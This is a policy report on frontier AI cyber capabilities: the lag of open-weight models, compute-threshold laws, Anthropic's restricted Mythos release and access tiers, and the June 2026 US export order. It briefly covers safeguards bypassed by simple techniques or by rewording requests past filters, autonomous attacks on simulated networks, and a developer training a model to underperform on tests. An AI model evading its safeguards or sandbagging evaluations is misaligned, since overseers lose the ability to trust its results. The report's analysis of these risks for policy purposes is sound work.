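*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the most recent measurement of the lag between open and closed models. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general capability index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

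The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. GLM-5.2 did best on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got no further than a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. CAISI, the US government's centre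 for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, is at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap has widened again.

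All these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of three months would really be nearly six. Companies with closed models also have stronger ones that they have not released. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A lag of between three months and a year fits most of the evidence, and a small group willing to wait that long can have capabilities that only a few companies had before.

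### Running scams on old graphics cards

Many attacks don't need a model near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) of RAND studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on ordinary computers. Puri first collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six standard tests. The model size needed to average 35 per cent had fallen about tenfold in a year.

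Puri then estimated how much computing a single person would need for several kinds of digital harm, including disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with fake images. Each estimate started from a real case. For a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit, for example, Puri calculated how much text had to be generated and how quickly. Puri measured the computing needed to produce text, images and sound on one GPU, an Nvidia V100, and ran many simulations, varying the assumed model size and message length.

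Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s would provide more computing power than any of the campaigns needed, even by the upper estimates. Puri says they would cost thousands of dollars on eBay. American export controls did not cover these chips.

This shows that computing power is not the barrier to such attacks, but it doesn't show that the attacks would work. Puri assumed that models of this size are good enough, and concedes that nobody has fully proved it. Some evidence supports the assumption. In one experiment, for example, a model with seven billion parameters wrote more persuasive political messages than a human comparison group did. But the influence campaigns that AI companies have caught produced plenty of text and reached few readers. Fraud is more worrying, because a criminal who sends 10,000 messages may need only one victim.

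The simulations also say little about biological weapons or about breaking into well-defended networks, where a more capable model would probably help more.

### Four laws and their thresholds

Puri argues that governments concentrate too much on large models. Some laws apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. On Nvidia's H100 chip, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million GPU-hours and cost about $240 million at $3.50 an hour. Training with 10²⁵ operations would cost a tenth of that.

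The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Everyone who offers such a model in the EU, with stricter duties for models presumed to pose "systemic risk" because they used more than 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Stricter duties: testing, reducing risks, security and reports of serious incidents |
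| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. Extra duties: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
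| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The three state laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing about risks, and they set no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A safety framework, for instance, is a company's own account of how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Fines can reach $1 million in California and for a first violation in New York, which is little for a company that spends billions a quarter on computing. The EU can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

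Lawmakers have good reasons to use size thresholds. A university group or a ten-person start-up can't afford a compliance department, and a rule that covered everyone who trains a model would mostly burden people who pose no danger. Large companies can afford to comply, and there are few enough of them that officials can read what they file. A developer also knows before training begins how much computation it plans to use, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

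The strongest argument for laws with a size threshold follows from the work of Pilz and colleagues. If new capabilities appear first at the companies with the most computing power, a law that covers those companies will cover the first model able to do something dangerous. Officials then learn of the danger while few people have access to the model. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

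### Small developers, modifiers and foreign releases

Small developers are mostly exempt by design. Hardly any small group has $24 million for computing, let alone $240 million. The EU's basic rules apply to smaller models too, because the European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations, which cost about $240,000, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. But those rules cover documentation and copyright, and they are lighter still for open-source models. None of the four laws applies to someone who only uses a model to commit a crime, because ordinary criminal law covers that.

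Some very capable models also fall below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. On Epoch AI's index, it scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a closed American model from July 2025 that may have used 86 times as much computation, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative. Epoch AI's figures for the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were also below 10²⁵, and even its rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was below 10²⁶. Newer open models may exceed the EU's threshold.

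People who modify an existing model are harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model at the EU's threshold, that would be about $8 million of computing. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the state's threshold.

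Larger changes can also escape these laws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training done after a model's long initial training. Those gains made GLM-5.3 the best open model at hacking. Few others who modify models have Z.ai's expertise, but the example shows that a model's dangerous abilities can grow a lot without a new base model.

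New York's legislature tried to address copying in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would still have missed cheaper copies. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and an open-source licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe, but a fine has little effect on a company with no European customers, and the Commission can't recall weights that have already been released.

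American states are in a weaker position. Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (some $43 million) for 2024, less than a tenth of the states' $500 million threshold. Its revenue has probably grown since, but a company can evidently build a leading open model while earning too little to count as a large developer. Amazon earns more than enough, so the state laws would cover it if Ergo took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but they would not cover a stranger who downloads Ergo and removes its safeguards. The federal government has not closed the gap either. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (August 2026), the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not yet cover open models.

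### Lowering the thresholds

A fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to a model's capabilities every year. At Ho's tenfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold because they keep using more computing, but more and more developers would reach today's dangerous capabilities while staying below it. But the Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and California's Department of Technology has to consider each year whether the state's definitions need updating.

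Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes a much stricter threshold. Governments would agree to forbid any training above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett does not ask for this today, but wants governments to track chips and keep their production concentrated so that the scheme remains possible. That option would be lost if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, or if somebody published the weights of one, because governments would then have to watch even small clusters. Barnett admits that nobody knows how close that point is.

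Lowering thresholds far enough to catch the harms that Puri studied would be very disruptive. Puri measured five ordinary uses of AI, including protein research, spam detection and transcribing customer service calls, and each needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. The computing used for one biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. This comparison applies more to limits on chips than to the four laws, because it mostly concerns the computing needed to run models, while the laws count only the computing used to train them.

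Puri would rather have regulators test what a model can do, whatever its size. That is sensible in principle, but tests go out of date quickly, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them. In the EU, the Commission can already declare that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users.

Testing an open-weight model is not much use unless it happens before release. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and voluntarily delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to work on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards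 most of the time. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights were due out.

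## Claude Mythos: release to selected users first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing. The company decided not to offer it to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. This went much further than what Z.ai did in August 2026, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose hacking ability comes from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. That makes the ability hard to remove, because a model that can repair a program can usually also find ways to break into it.

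Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The plan was to repair widely used software before attackers had an equally good model. Repairing a flaw in a web browser protects everyone who installs the update, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations could in principle protect billions of people.

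### Tests on simulated networks

Anthropic gains from a reputation for powerful models, so independent tests of them matter. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. One is "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

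The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step simulation that the institute later gave to GLM-5.2. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that run industrial machinery. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by May a newer version had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

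Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a careful organisation. The testers gave the model network access and told it to attack, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

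### More than 10,000 flaws

At the launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

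Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). With about 50 partners, that is an average of 200 each. CyberScoop reports more than 2,100 repairs in three weeks, but people made those with Claude Security, a product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, so the two figures can't be combined into a repair rate. The repairs do suggest that defenders could fix many flaws with a weaker model that anyone could buy.

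Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them because people still do much of the work. A developer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and get users to install it. A team that repairs ten flaws a week needs 20 weeks to repair 200, and the model may find more in the meantime. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and the open-weight model in Epoch AI's Firefox test used published fixes in this way. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report quoted by CyberScoop that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

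### One model, two names

At the beginning of June, Anthropic was still saying that it would not release Mythos-class models to the public, because its safeguards were not good enough. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which it presented as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. The same day, it launched Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

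Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to Opus 4.8.

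Anthropic kept the arrangement after a US government order took both models off the market for part of June. In the current version, which dates from 9 November, anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 once a partner had used up its free credits, so the price of this class of model fell by about two-thirds in seven months.

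Selling one model under two names gives ordinary customers most of its abilities without the expense of training a second model. But only the safeguards separate the two products, so someone who words a request in a way that Fable's filters miss gets the model's full abilities.

Anthropic has since made Mythos available through security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a result, such as an alert or a suggested repair (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer cannot ask the model for an attack. Claude Security, for example, now uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's own code, and a person has to approve every repair. An attacker could still use a list of unrepaired flaws, so it matters whether customers own the code they scan.

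### Who can get Mythos

Security professionals who want direct access apply through a scheme that Anthropic expanded in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants have to show | What it unlocks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, basic account security | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual |
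| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of professional testing, background checks and controlled devices | Authorised break-ins, writing attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

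Glasswing's members are moving to Specialized Access. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses, and none loosens the biology filters.

The lowest tier is open even to independent researchers, who need a paid subscription, a passport or similar document, a phone camera for a possible selfie and an account of their work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Small groups can therefore still qualify for Mythos, but the programme reserves the most aggressive uses for people who can show that they do such work professionally. The line between those uses and the rest is not sharp, because confirming that a flaw is real can involve much of the work of exploiting it. The programme also relies on organisations to vouch for many of their own security measures, such as background checks on staff.

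OpenAI already had a similar system, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Approved users met fewer refusals when they did security work. Researchers who needed a more permissive model had to apply for an invitation. In April OpenAI began offering vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version it had trained to refuse less of this work. Both companies thus require more from users who want help with attacks than from those doing routine defence. OpenAI trained a separate version for its most trusted users, whereas Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around one model.

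### Three bands and a hospital

These programmes are forms of differential access, a strategy in which a developer gives defenders a dangerous capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than everyone else. It has three bands:

- **Promote access** suits low-risk abilities. The developer lets everyone use the model, perhaps publishes its weights, and may pay or train defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access** suits abilities of medium risk. The developer checks who users are, controls which functions they get and watches for misuse.
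- **Deny by default** suits the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give anyone the advantages of a national intelligence agency. Only a few vetted defenders get the model, sometimes under supervision. In the extreme case, nobody outside the developer and the government does.

The choice depends on the defender as well as the model. A developer should ask how much harm an attack on the defender would do and whether the defender could keep a powerful model secure. A hospital has a strong claim to help because an attack can delay treatment, but its security team may be four people who also reset passwords, and a thief might steal their login to the model.

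Suppose this team asks for a model that finds flaws. If the model only explains alerts and recognises known faults, the developer should promote access by offering it cheaply and helping the staff set it up. If it can also confirm that a new flaw is exploitable, the developer should manage access by verifying the hospital, admitting named staff, limiting them to the hospital's own systems and recording what they do.

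A model that can take over a network from start to finish would fall under deny by default. The hospital would not get the model, but a vetted testing firm could use it to attack the hospital's network with the hospital's consent and report the results. Anthropic's rules are more generous and suggest that a hospital would normally belong in Defense Access, which includes Mythos with some safeguards still on.

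Mythos might not solve a hospital's main problem, because hospitals buy scanners and record systems from manufacturers and generally can't repair the software themselves. Giving the model to the manufacturers may protect more patients.

### Nine weeks' head start

The public got Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing launched. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, write that defenders such as Firefox's developer, Mozilla, used the private version to fix flaws before anyone could exploit them. They think a few weeks "might have been all that defenders needed". The benefit is plausible but unmeasured, because nobody can count the attacks this prevented. Still, nine weeks is a much longer adaptation buffer than ARTEX left.

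A short head start works for software because a fix can reach millions of machines within days. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. Holding back a model with dangerous biological skills for nine weeks would therefore achieve much less.

Even for software, the head start helps mainly against new flaws in widely used programs, not against the old, neglected ones that ARTEX's users mostly exploited. An organisation that never installs updates gains nothing when a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw.

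Rivals also limit how long a head start can last. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially beat the faster trend. Open models are some months behind. Anthropic wrote in June that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner", and that it wanted Glasswing to push institutions to prepare for them.

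### Who was left out

Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June. The new partners included companies in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) mentions a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. The new partners came from just over 15 countries, according to ChatAI's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries* (2026), so most countries had no new partner.

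Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations protects the most people per partner. But fewer than 20 countries have that many inhabitants, so an attack on the only electricity company in a smaller country would affect fewer people than that even if it cut off the entire population. People there benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but nobody is checking the systems used only in their country.

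The verification programme is open to many more applicants, though its requirements favour established firms in rich countries. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in public registries, and some countries may not have these online. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must accept a review involving the US government.

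Early access is also commercially valuable. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while some of their competitors presumably did not. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic, a private company, was in effect deciding which firms could offer the best defence, though the White House reportedly also influenced access by delaying a wider rollout, partly because of a shortage of computing power.

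Volunteers maintain much of the most widely used open-source software, and they have little money for security. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and announced a fund of $35 million in credits in August, meant to pay for repairs as well as scans. But the credits pay only for the use of a model, and volunteers still have to review its output in their limited free time.

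### Stolen and shared accounts

An attacker who can't get approval may try to use an approved user's account. One group of ARTEX users was already stealing access keys for AI models, and an approved employee could also share or sell a login.

The risk of a compromised account grows with the number of approved organisations. If each had a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. These figures are illustrative, but they show why wider access requires better security at each organisation.

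Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, so a password alone is not enough to log in. Until 15 December 2026, members of the lowest tier may use access keys that expire within seven days. After that, they need a login method that resists fake sign-in pages, and long-lived keys are no longer allowed. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices. Anthropic normally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse. Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but an attacker may need only a few hours to find a valuable flaw and would still know about it after the account is closed.

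### The November pause

Amodei (2026) argued on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei writes that the company's misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause will last until the filters improve and has already delayed some launches.

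The limited release of Claude Mythos is separate from Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late, although some coverage treated the two as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the delay is mainly meant to give the company time to secure its model weights and improve alignment (making a model behave as intended). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

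The pause on releases follows from selling one model under two names. If the filters can't reliably recognise dangerous requests, Anthropic has no safe version to sell to the public, however carefully it vets the users of the restricted version. Waiting puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei describes even six weeks as "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the filters take longer than that to improve, a rival may release an equally strong model to the public first.

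## The US export order of June 2026 and the review of new models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for reviewing new models ten days before the ban, and the government still has not published that system's rules.

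### Up to 30 days of early access

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS reports that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its release, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, the government asks for up to 30 days.

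The review process in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts with classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

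Companies do not have to take part, and the order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. It does not define a trusted partner or say when the public gets a model, so a second wait of any length may follow the 30 days. The tests cover only hacking, so a model dangerous only because of its skill in biology would not count as covered.

### Off in an evening, back in stages

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected defenders on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The government reportedly believed that someone had found a way around Fable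 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day as the letter, Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company was removing both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

A second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

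Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to find and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

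OpenAI also delayed its next model, without a Commerce letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

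### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The letter of 12 June was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and public restrictions often follow. But no earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

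The letter also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. The rule was designed for laboratories and factories, where an employer knows who its staff are and can check their citizenship.

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet usually knows far less. An internet address or a payment card suggests where a customer is, but doesn't show citizenship. Even a passport may not be enough, since export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. Business customers are even harder to check, because one account may serve a whole office. If one worker in 20 is a foreign national, a company with 50 employees has about a 92 per cent chance of employing at least one. Anthropic said it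 could not block foreign users alone at such short notice, so Americans lost access as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

### Was it legal?

The letter cited two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

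Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about diversion, but raises several doubts about the government's legal authority. If the letter controlled the models themselves, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought Commerce did not already have it. Finally, a risk involving particular countries is an odd reason to require a licence for users from every country.

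An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allows.

### Licensing by letter

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, gave the government's fullest public defence when he testified in Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that lawmakers asked whether the letter had followed a complaint from Amazon's chief executive. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Other departments did not formally review the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

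Critics on both left and right saw the government's actions as a licensing system without published rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made much the same case and warned that a president could use secret approvals to favour friendly companies, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

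These critics are right that the review is less voluntary than the June order suggests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products in an evening is likely to agree when officials ask it to limit a launch.

Some critics also suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the June order looked like another attempt to punish the company. The evidence is mixed. The government gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request, even though Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before launch. But officials say that Anthropic did not respond seriously to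 their concerns, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. They also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable dispute. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. On 10 June, two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory tests, and Axios headlined its report *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company objected to the process. It wanted a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a product to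 defend, but the last argument is reasonable. No company can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around, so a regulator has to decide how much weakness is acceptable, and the June letter gave no such standard.

### Seven pages that nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review framework. They finished it around the start of August but did not publish it. On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and later sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. The government still declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

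According to a letter of 30 October, the government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for it, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged or internal discussions. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the framework.

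Some secrecy makes sense. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign agencies would learn what worries the Americans. But these reasons do not justify hiding how long a review can last, who decides, or how a company can appeal.

The secrecy also affects competition, because a start-up that has never seen the framework can't prepare for it. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

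On 29 September the White House added a public agreement, the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as asking companies to police themselves, and reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

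### Amodei's proposals for a law

In June Anthropic proposed a law that would base fines on a company's worldwide revenue and raise them for repeated violations. Quartz reports that the company wanted state AI laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict. On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a law on frontier models. The details in the table come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), and the last column is a judgement.

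| Principle | What companies would have to accept | Effect on misuse by small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Indirect; officials would hear of a dangerous ability sooner |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block a release or internal use | Direct, if the tests cover safeguards as well as abilities |
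| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee | Indirect; they might notice weak filters or poor monitoring |
| Speed limits on self-improvement | For example, a wait before a much stronger model may help to build the next one | Little; the main aim is to keep AI under human control |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast abilities advance across the industry | Uncertain; it depends on whether other countries slow down too |

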